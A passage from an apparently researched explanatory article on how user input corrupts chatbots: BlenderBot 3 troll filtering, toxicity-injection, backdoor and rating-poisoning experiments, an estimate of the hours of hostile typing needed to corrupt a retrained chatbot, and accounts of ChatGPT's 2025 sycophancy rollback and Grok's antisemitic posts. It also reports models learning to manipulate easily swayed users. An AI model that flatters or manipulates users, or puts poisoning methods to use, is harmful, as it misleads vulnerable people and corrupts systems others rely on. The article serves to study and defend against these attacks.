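Gaslight trolls matter because a chatbot that imitates its users treats every message as an example of good conversation. An insult typed to MegaHAL therefore worked like an unsafe message marked safe. Ju and colleagues make the same point about BlenderBot 3, whose users did not label their own messages.

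The researchers used a safety classifier, already trained on other data, to look for trolls in BlenderBot 3's conversations. They tested it on 527 messages from 81 conversations, and it identified bad messages more accurately when they also considered the same user's other messages. The trolls had no influence over the classifier's training, but it may miss kinds of abuse that its training data did not include.

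### Asking several people about each message

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposed having several users label every message so that the operator can compare the users. In his simulations, each of 200 messages went to five users picked at random from a pool of 50. Latent class analysis, a statistical method, then sorted the messages into two groups and estimated how often each user labeled the messages in each group safe.

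The method doesn't assume that most users are honest. A troll who gives the wrong label 95% of the time is as informative as a helper who gives the right one 95% of the time, because the operator can reverse the troll's answers. But the operator can't tell from the labels alone which group of utterances is safe, so Ilagan assumed that the larger one was. This is reasonable for a chatbot's own replies if the chatbot behaves decently most of the time.

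He compared latent class analysis with a majority vote. If 90% of users are trolls who flip 95% of their labels, and helpers make mistakes 5% of the time, a randomly chosen user is right 14% of the time, and a majority of five such users is right about 2% of the time. Latent class analysis was highly accurate here. But when 90% of users were trolls who labelled at random, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote, because random labels have no pattern to reverse.

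Random assignment also prevents a gaslight troll from choosing which messages to label. The analysis cannot use data from anyone who gives every message the same label, so the operator would have to drop safe trolls and unsafe trolls. If there were many of them, too little data might remain for the method to work.

A more careful attacker might still evade the filter. The model gives each user a fixed error rate for each group of messages, so someone who deliberately mislabelled only messages that mentioned left-handed people could look trustworthy.

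The method also requires a lot of work from users. Each had to label about 20 messages, five times as many as if each message needed only one label, and some of those messages might come from strangers' private conversations. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare his method directly with the filters of Ju and colleagues, so it isn't clear which works better against the same trolls.

### BlenderBot 3x

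Xu and colleagues described the retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, in June 2023. They first tried several ways of training a smaller model, with 3 billion weights, on the conversations. When they trained it to imitate the humans' messages without filtering them, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated good fell from about 83% to 79%. Crowdworkers had judged a third of those messages bad, but the researchers had mixed the messages with a lot of other training data, which probably limited the damage.

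Training on the chatbot's own replies gave much better results. A second model, called a reward model, labelled each reply good or bad, and the training made the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. After two rounds, the reward model rated 94.5% of the small model's replies good, although the same reward model had chosen the training examples.

There is little sign that many trolls tried to influence the reward model through the feedback buttons, though they could have. When trained on 94,428 votes from users, the model agreed with a panel of crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Dropping the votes of untrustworthy users raised this to only 82.0%, a much smaller gain than in SafetyMix. Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback was sincere even in adversarial conversations. Training on about 23,000 ratings from paid crowdworkers helped more, giving an accuracy of 88.8%.

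Learning from ratings did not make the small model safer with hostile users. In the most adversarial conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64% to 60%. The share rose above 99% only after the researchers added examples of how to decline sensitive subjects and examples that discouraged the model from declining harmless ones. They measured this with the same safety classifier that had selected the unsafe examples for training, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

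For the full-size model, the researchers discarded replies rated good from conversations in which the user had sent unsafe messages. This is the kind of user-level filter Ju and colleagues recommended. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the inappropriate share fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These figures come from conversations without unsafe messages, so they are weak evidence of how the new version would handle trolls. Meta also tried it on the public site, where users liked more of its replies than of the old version's and disliked slightly fewer.

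So a chatbot can improve by learning from a public that includes many trolls, at least over one cycle of collection and retraining. Ju and colleagues had left open whether errors would build up or correct themselves over many cycles. BlenderBot 3x does not resolve this, because most of its training conversations were with the original model.

Meta released more than 353,000 conversations, with about 6.2 million messages, from users who had agreed to share them. The project page by Xu and colleagues has versions that leave out every conversation in which the human triggered a safety classifier. Researchers can use the filtered versions to avoid most of the abuse, or the full set to study how people attack a chatbot.

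## How much hostile input it takes: controlled experiments

Researchers who simulate a chatbot's users can train the same chatbot several times and change only the share of hostile conversations. Meta could count the trolls who talked to BlenderBot 3 but had no control over their number.

### Retraining on conversations with automated trolls

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023), Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose developer periodically retrains it on what its users say. Like MITRE, they treat Tay as a real case of a toxicity injection attack.

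Each simulated conversation had ten turns, five of them from the user. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and an automated agent played the troll. The researchers then retrained the chatbot once on 60,000 user messages (about 12,000 conversations' worth), each with the three turns before it.

The researchers attacked two small chatbots. DD-BART had 140 million weights and was trained on everyday English dialogues. Meta trained the other, an early version of BlenderBot with 400 million weights, on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

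The response toxicity rate measures the damage as the share of test prompts that get a toxic reply. A separate classifier judged the replies, but it missed about a third of the toxic comments in its own test, so the true rates are probably higher. The table shows the results for the most elaborate attack, in which the troll was a chatbot trained on abusive Reddit comments.

| Hostile share of conversations | DD-BART, clean prompts | DD-BART, toxic prompts | BlenderBot, clean prompts | BlenderBot, toxic prompts |
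|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 52.9% | 5.6% | 34.2% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% | 42.9% |

When 1% of the input was hostile, a polite user would hardly notice anything, but DD-BART answered almost a tenth of toxic prompts with abuse. Because the troll usually sent several insults in one conversation, many training examples had an insult in the preceding turns and another as the reply. Polite users were at real risk only when the hostile share was higher. Raising it from 10% to 30% increased DD-BART's toxic replies to clean prompts more than sixfold.

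The content of the troll's messages mattered as much as their frequency. Random abusive tweets at a 40% dose led the chatbot to give toxic replies to only 1.9% of clean prompts, a lower rate than insults that fitted the conversation produced at a 10% dose. The chatbot apparently learned abuse more easily when it made sense as a reply.

The researchers also planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. When 10% of conversations were hostile, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of prompts containing the trigger and 1.3% of the others. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6% of prompts containing the trigger under the same attack, but a version with more repetitive insults raised that to 71%.

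### Filters, and a defence that does more than filter

At a 30% dose, using a toxicity classifier to filter out messages before training cut the rate of DD-BART's toxic replies to toxic prompts from 60.5% to 5.9%. Weeks and colleagues then had the troll, which had no access to the developer's classifier, reword its insults to get past a different one. The rate rose to 36.7% with the same filter. Adding a second filter on the chatbot's replies lowered it to 18.2%, still far above the 0.6% rate for a chatbot that had not been attacked.

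Several of the same researchers later built a stronger defence. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) first use a safety-trained language model to judge whether each training conversation is safe to continue. They keep the flagged conversations but replace the toxic reply with a polite one. Finally, they train the chatbot to prefer the polite reply to the toxic one. Training against the abuse that the language model catches may also counteract abuse that it misses.

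The experiments used Llama 2 (a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta), BART and BlenderBot. One test used openly offensive replies, and the other used three harms that are harder to spot: agreeing with a toxic remark, giving a biased opinion and ignoring signs that a user is at risk. The table gives Llama 2's toxic replies to toxic prompts.

| Training of Llama 2 | Offensive replies, 30% of the data | Harder-to-spot harms, 10% of the data |
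|---|---|---|
| No hostile data | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Hostile data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Best filter alone | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Full Optimus, same classifier | 1.2% | 3.2% |

The smaller dose did more damage, so a percentage means little without the kind of harm. These figures also can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The injection rate in *Optimus* is the share of training examples, whereas the earlier study counted conversations with at least one toxic message. The test prompts and the judging classifier also differ. At a nominal 30%, BlenderBot's rate of toxic responses to toxic prompts was 40.1% in the earlier study and 14.2% in *Optimus*.

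The contrast is even greater with clean prompts, which drew almost no toxic replies in Cheruvu and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that their hostile and clean examples came from different datasets, so the models could learn to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. The earlier troll instead inserted abuse into otherwise ordinary conversations.

The researchers reran the earlier attack on DD-BART with the reworded insults, which allows a direct comparison. Without a defence, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 54.8% of toxic prompts. The two filters reduced this to 18.1%, and Optimus reduced it to 0.6%.

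### Poisoning through ratings

An attacker can poison a model through ratings alone by asking for a reply that might come out true or false and approving it when it is false. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) on Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion weights. Their training set contained 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious.

The attacker tried to make the model treat a fictional animal called a wag as real. The model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts included the question "What is a wag?" Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

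The attack also worked with false financial headlines. The model preferred them 34% of the time without the attack, and 73% of the time with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the wag and the financial news, as many as 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000 had no effect on the model's answers to open questions. When 5,000 out of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, and 200 malicious ratings were enough to put a known security flaw into 60% of the model's programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it something new.

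The training method also mattered. Those results come from KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies where one is preferred, the wag attack reached only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls these results comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 51% and 65%.

Ratings can also do harm without an attacker. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user gets a chatbot to break its safety rules and then responds approvingly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users, 2% of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others properly, so the damage would be almost invisible in their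 average behaviour.

### Count or share

Having many ordinary users makes a chatbot harder to corrupt if an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, because their messages dilute the hostile ones. It doesn't help if the attack needs only a fixed number of examples.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stays roughly the same as the model grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20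 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The pattern also held in the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor in this case made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that makes a model leak its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the leakage stayed at roughly 6% to 7% as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

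A trigger phrase resembles a context that was new to MegaHAL. Ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase, so nothing in the clean data counteracts what the attacker teaches the model about it. If an attacker wants abusive answers to ordinary questions, the clean data does counteract the attack, and the share of hostile messages probably matters more. Weeks and colleagues always trained on 60,000 messages, so the number and share of hostile messages rose together, and their results can't settle this.

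For general damage to a model, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured perplexity on clean text, where a higher perplexity means worse predictions. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

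The constant $C$ and the exponent $a$ both changed with model size and training length. Doubling the corrupted share would double the damage if $a$ were 1 and quadruple it if $a$ were 2. Adding clean text lowers $\varepsilon$ and so reduces this kind of damage.

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an obsolete 19th-century bird name. The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its replies to Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the figure rose to 72%. Other users rarely got such replies.

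Their explanation is that the 600 examples alone didn't show whether the old-fashioned answers were tied to birds or to Michael, and the clean examples showed that it was Michael. The number of poisoned examples still mattered, since a similar model reached only 8% with 100 of them, compared with 77% with 600. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

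The same number of poisoned examples can have different effects, depending on how often each one mentions the attacker's chosen name or term. *PoisonForge* (2026) used ten poisoned examples, or 1% of the training data, on twelve models. The attack succeeded 26% of the time when each example mentioned the name or term once, and 58% when each mentioned it five times.

### A language model that learns as people talk

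These experiments all used batch retraining. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested online learning by updating a 1.5-billion-weight language model after every 16 claims. Up to half of the claims were lies, and the rest were true facts about invented people. Each claim appeared only twice, though the program also replayed some earlier ones.

The model trained on the claims that were most surprising to it, a common way of choosing what to learn. This rule selects lies that contradict what the model has already learned, because such lies are always surprising. After training, the model asserted 84% to 93% of the lies. A full run through the stream took 5 to 12 minutes on a laptop.

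The researchers then tried a gated update with rollback, testing the model on unrelated facts after each update and undoing the update if the model had forgotten too many. This slowed learning but didn't keep the lies out, because a lie about one fact barely affects the others. Requiring a judge to approve each claim worked much better, though it was limited by the judge's accuracy. With a judge that was right 90% of the time, the model absorbed 17% of the lies about known facts, compared with 99.5% without one.

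### Converting a dose into hours

How long an attack takes depends on the chatbot's traffic and on how often the developer retrains it. Suppose it has $v$ conversations an hour and the developer retrains it every $R$ hours. To make up a share $s$ of the training data, attackers need

$$n = s\,v\,R$$

hostile conversations per cycle. If the developer takes another $D$ hours to train and release the new version, the first corrupted version appears $R + D$ hours after launch.

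If a chatbot like DD-BART launched at midnight and had 500 conversations an hour, its first day's data would be 12,000 conversations, as in the simulation. Its developer might retrain it every midnight and need two hours to release the result. A 10% dose of hostile input would be 1,200 conversations. At two minutes each, five people could type them in eight hours. They could start as late as 4 p.m. and still corrupt the version released at 2 a.m., 26 hours after launch. That version would give toxic replies to 3.4% of clean prompts. At five replies per conversation, that is about 85 toxic replies an hour, so the first would probably reach somebody within a minute or two.

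With weekly retraining, the same share would take 8,400 conversations, or 280 hours of typing, and the corrupted version would appear after 170 hours. If a backdoor needs only 250 hostile messages regardless of traffic, however, it would take 50 conversations, or 100 minutes of typing, on either schedule. Retraining less often would delay this attack but not make it harder. For a chatbot that learns after every message, $R$ and $D$ are close to zero, so the attack takes about as long as the typing.

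### How a live chatbot differs

A 10% share of hostile input is realistic for a public launch, since about 10% of the human messages to BlenderBot 3 were rude or inappropriate. But the people who sent those messages weren't choosing insults that would be easy to learn, so the messages may have had an effect closer to that of the random tweets. At 10%, those tweets led DD-BART to give toxic replies to only 0.6% of clean prompts.

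Weeks and colleagues simulated conversations but not user accounts, so the simulated developer couldn't ban trolls or limit how many messages each one sent. They also didn't test what happens over several cycles, when users talk to an already corrupted chatbot. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later safety training, but they did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened such a backdoor.

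Developers may also give ratings less influence than the experiments did. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, calls models that predict user ratings unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying something nice. The team uses the ratings only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies, so a hundred malicious ratings would probably affect its chatbots less than they affected Zephyr.

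Developers may also test a chatbot before it goes live. If a developer asked the corrupted DD-BART 300 ordinary questions, it would give about ten toxic replies at the 10% dose, enough to reveal the corruption. At a 1% dose, the developer would have a 70% chance of seeing none. Asking 300 hostile questions instead would produce about 29 toxic replies, compared with two from a clean version. Neither set would be likely to reveal a backdoor unless a question happened to contain the trigger.

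## Two withdrawals in 2025: ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched off its chatbot Grok on X (formerly Twitter) after it praised Hitler. Both companies said that users had influenced their chatbots, ChatGPT through their ratings and Grok through their posts. But neither company said that its model's weights changed while people were talking to it.

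### Five days of flattery

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Many users disagreed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a user who wrote about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

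By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night staff changed the system prompt (the instructions a developer puts before every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for about five days in total, and for about four after it had reached everyone.

### How sincere ratings can produce flattery

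OpenAI updated GPT-4o by batch retraining and had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in under a year. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

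The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". (Sycophancy here means excessive flattery or agreement.)

A simple formula shows how that could happen. Suppose a developer scores each answer as

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda\,U$$

where $Q$ is the score from the older signals, $U$ is the score from user ratings and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the ratings. OpenAI hasn't published its own formula, and the numbers that follow are invented. Somebody asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for $Q$ and 0.5 for $U$, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The switch comes at $\lambda = 1/3$.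 The older signals still prefer the frank answer as much as they ever did, but training now pushes the model the other way.

This can happen even when users give honest feedback, such as clicking thumbs-up on a compliment they liked. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a sycophantic model more than a less flattering one, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person after talking to it. A thumbs-up would record that they liked the answer, but not its effect on their willingness to repair the conflict. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that labels rewarding affirmation teach a model to confuse emotional support with agreement.

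The usual defences against trolls don't help much here. The filters that Ju and colleagues tested flag people whose judgements differ from everyone else's, but these ratings come from ordinary users who largely agree with one another. Having more users doesn't help either. More honest ratings can dilute the ones an attacker plants, but here they would only give OpenAI a more precise measurement of how much users like flattery.

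Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* had offered its results as evidence against training models to maximise user feedback.

It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that fresher data and changes to memory may also have contributed, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer as writing that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, some of the flattery came from the instructions, and the Sunday-night change would have removed that part immediately.

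It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as something the company already used to teach its models, but the second account called them an "additional reward signal". OpenAI may have used ratings less directly before April, for example to choose training data, but it didn't say whether it had.

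### Why the checks didn't stop it

Before deciding whether to release the ChatGPT update, OpenAI tested candidate versions on mathematics, coding and chat, ran safety checks and had experienced staff talk to them. It also ran an A/B test, giving a new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version.

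Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. These measurements were almost bound to miss the problem, because a model trained to please users will do well on a test of whether users are pleased. A useful check would have had to measure something else, such as how often the model endorses a bad plan.

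OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The people clicking thumbs-up weren't malicious, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users who were.

OpenAI says that its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that it hadn't explicitly made sycophancy part of their testing and some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more definite warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate the user and created a channel on the company's internal chat service to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to its testers' judgement, a decision it later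 described as "the wrong call".

### Restoring a version that also flattered

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Since March, people had been emailing Altman about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which they said understood them as nobody else did. So the rollback removed the most flattering version but restored one that was still too flattering. The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases aren't confined to the days when HH was in use, so they don't show how much harm that update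 did.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had said it would change how it used feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs-up clicks as a reward.

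Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on an outage. But three months after the rollback, technologists at Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. They also wanted to know who had authorised the release. Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

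In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Many users missed the old personality, and according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Users' preference for a warm chatbot could therefore affect which model OpenAI offered, even if the training didn't change.

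### Grok and the posts it answered

X users can call on Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. Grok replies publicly, and its context includes the earlier posts in the thread.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to other code added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff tested the instructions and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

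Suppose somebody on X posts "Left-handed people are thieves", a second person agrees, and a third asks @grok what it thinks. Grok might ordinarily dispute the claim, but if it has been instructed to reflect the tone of the thread, it is more likely to join in, and its reply becomes part of the context for the next one. This context does not carry over when someone asks about left-handed people in another thread. xAI said the instructions had made Grok reinforce users' existing leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

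xAI gave 16 hours as the time the fault was live. It disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific on 8 July, which is 16 hours and 13 minutes after the faulty change, so the figure agrees with the company's own clock times. That this is almost exactly how long Tay lasted is a coincidence.

The company also said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so Grok kept running for at least three hours afterwards. The company eventually switched it off because of "increased abusive usage". Users had probably realised what Grok would say and were encouraging it, which would have made the replies worse even though its weights and instructions weren't changing. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

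### Why deleting instructions can be enough

The probability that a model gives a particular reply depends on its weights, its instructions and the thread it is replying to. If xAI restores the old instructions and never changed the weights, each possible reply to the same thread is as likely as it was before the fault. The hostile posts have then left nothing in the model to remove, and the company doesn't have to look for an older copy.

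xAI deleted the instructions, reorganised the surrounding code and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had caused trouble. It also published the new system prompt.

OpenAI's repair had to go further because the April update had changed the model's weights. Instructions added on Sunday night could discourage flattery, but the new weights still made the model prone to it, so staff also had to restore older ones.

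Deleting Grok's instructions didn't remove what it had already said, or what people had said about it. Later that month, users who asked the new model, Grok 4, for its surname could get the answer "MechaHitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the web, and the results put the viral meme about Grok calling itself by that name into its context. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its fix, a new instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's own identity.

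It could also return through training. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that xAI trains Grok on posts from X. If the company trained a later version on unfiltered posts from July 2025, Grok's own antisemitic replies could help shape the new weights.

### Doubts about xAI's explanation

All of this assumes that xAI was right to say the fault was independent of the underlying model. Its first statement suggested otherwise, since xAI said then that X's millions of users helped it to "identify and update the model where training could be improved". It also said it had started to block hate speech before Grok could post it, so a filter may partly explain why Grok behaved better afterwards.

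Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted that this one line could have produced Nazi rhetoric. He told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. But he spoke before xAI disclosed the outdated instructions, so he was not discussing those.

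Instructions can change a model's answers quickly. The programmer Lucas Hansen made this point on the morning of 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), and the New York Times later tested it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using the system prompts that xAI had given it on different dates. By the 11 July prompt, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. It still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the prompts had limited power. The test covered ordinary political opinions, and shifting those is a much smaller change than getting a model to praise Hitler.

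The timing is a more serious problem for xAI. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes a reply that the technology site Gizmodo had reported on Sunday 6 July, the day before the faulty change. A user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films, and Grok answered with a conspiracy theory about Jewish executives. Outdated instructions added late on Monday can't explain that reply, but the published "politically incorrect" line might, and so might an update that Musk had promoted the previous Friday.

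xAI deleted the published line after the outburst, but on 15 July it brought back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder mentions no later outburst. This is weak evidence that the line alone wasn't enough to cause the outburst on 8 July, and that the outdated instructions made it much worse.

Other critics disputed that users had manipulated Grok. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified", according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. An antisemitic reply in a thread with no hostile posts would show that hostile posts weren't necessary. The instructions could still be the cause, however, because the line about offending people applied in every thread.

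xAI called the outburst an isolated incident, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. But Grok had malfunctioned in a similar way in May, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed that on an "unauthorized change", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could read them. In July the outdated lines came from other code, so a person reading the published prompt probably wouldn't have seen them. xAI says it tests both the model and the complete bot before releasing changes, but it hasn't explained how this change got through.

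### Comparison with the public story of Tay

In the usual story, trolls taught Tay to be racist and it then abused innocent people. The table compares that story with the companies' accounts of the two later failures.

| | Tay, in the usual story | GPT-4o update | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users supplied | Abusive messages | Mostly sincere ratings | Posts in public threads |
| What the model stored | Racist language, learned during the day | A tendency to flatter, learned before release | Nothing |
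| Who could get bad replies | Anyone who talked to Tay | Anyone using the new version | Mainly people in threads with hostile posts |
| How the company undid it | Took Tay offline | Restored earlier weights | Deleted the instructions |

The ChatGPT case is the better-documented example of users changing what a chatbot says to other people, although no trolls were involved and the change required a full round of training. It doesn't show how long corruption takes, because OpenAI hasn't said when it collected the users' ratings, and the model already had the fault when the first user received the update.

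Grok's replies were much more like Tay's, but by xAI's account the fault was closer to Tay's "repeat after me" than to learning. In both cases users supplied hostile words, and something the developer had written made the chatbot go along with them. Grok composed its own sentences, though, and it could pick up the hostility from one person's post while answering someone else, so one user could corrupt another's reply without the model learning anything.

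## Cursor: a coding tool retrained on live use within hours

In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, described a model that it retrained several times a day on users' reactions. Six months later it described a similar process for a far larger model. Cursor is the clearest counterexample to the view that developers no longer let their products learn quickly from users.

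The smaller model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next change as they type. Composer is an agent that takes a request in words, then edits files and runs commands. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but all published accounts of its live training predate the new name.

### Tab: accepted and rejected suggestions

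Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, it displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how these choices become training data. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's actions more likely when they earn a high score, called the reward.

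In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore earns more reward on average than showing nothing only if users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

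To update the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ makes suggestion $a$ when the code is in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. Accepting a suggestion makes the model more likely to repeat it, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. With the example's rewards, three rejections of a suggestion cancel one acceptance.

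The average in this formula covers suggestions from the current model. Once the weights change, the old data come from a previous model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can update the weights again. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or an average of more than 25 million every 1.5 hours, though many of them would have produced no suggestion.

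The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

Jackson and colleagues describe fast releases of Tab but mention no test that a version had to pass before reaching users. Cursor may have had one.

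### Composer: a new version every five hours

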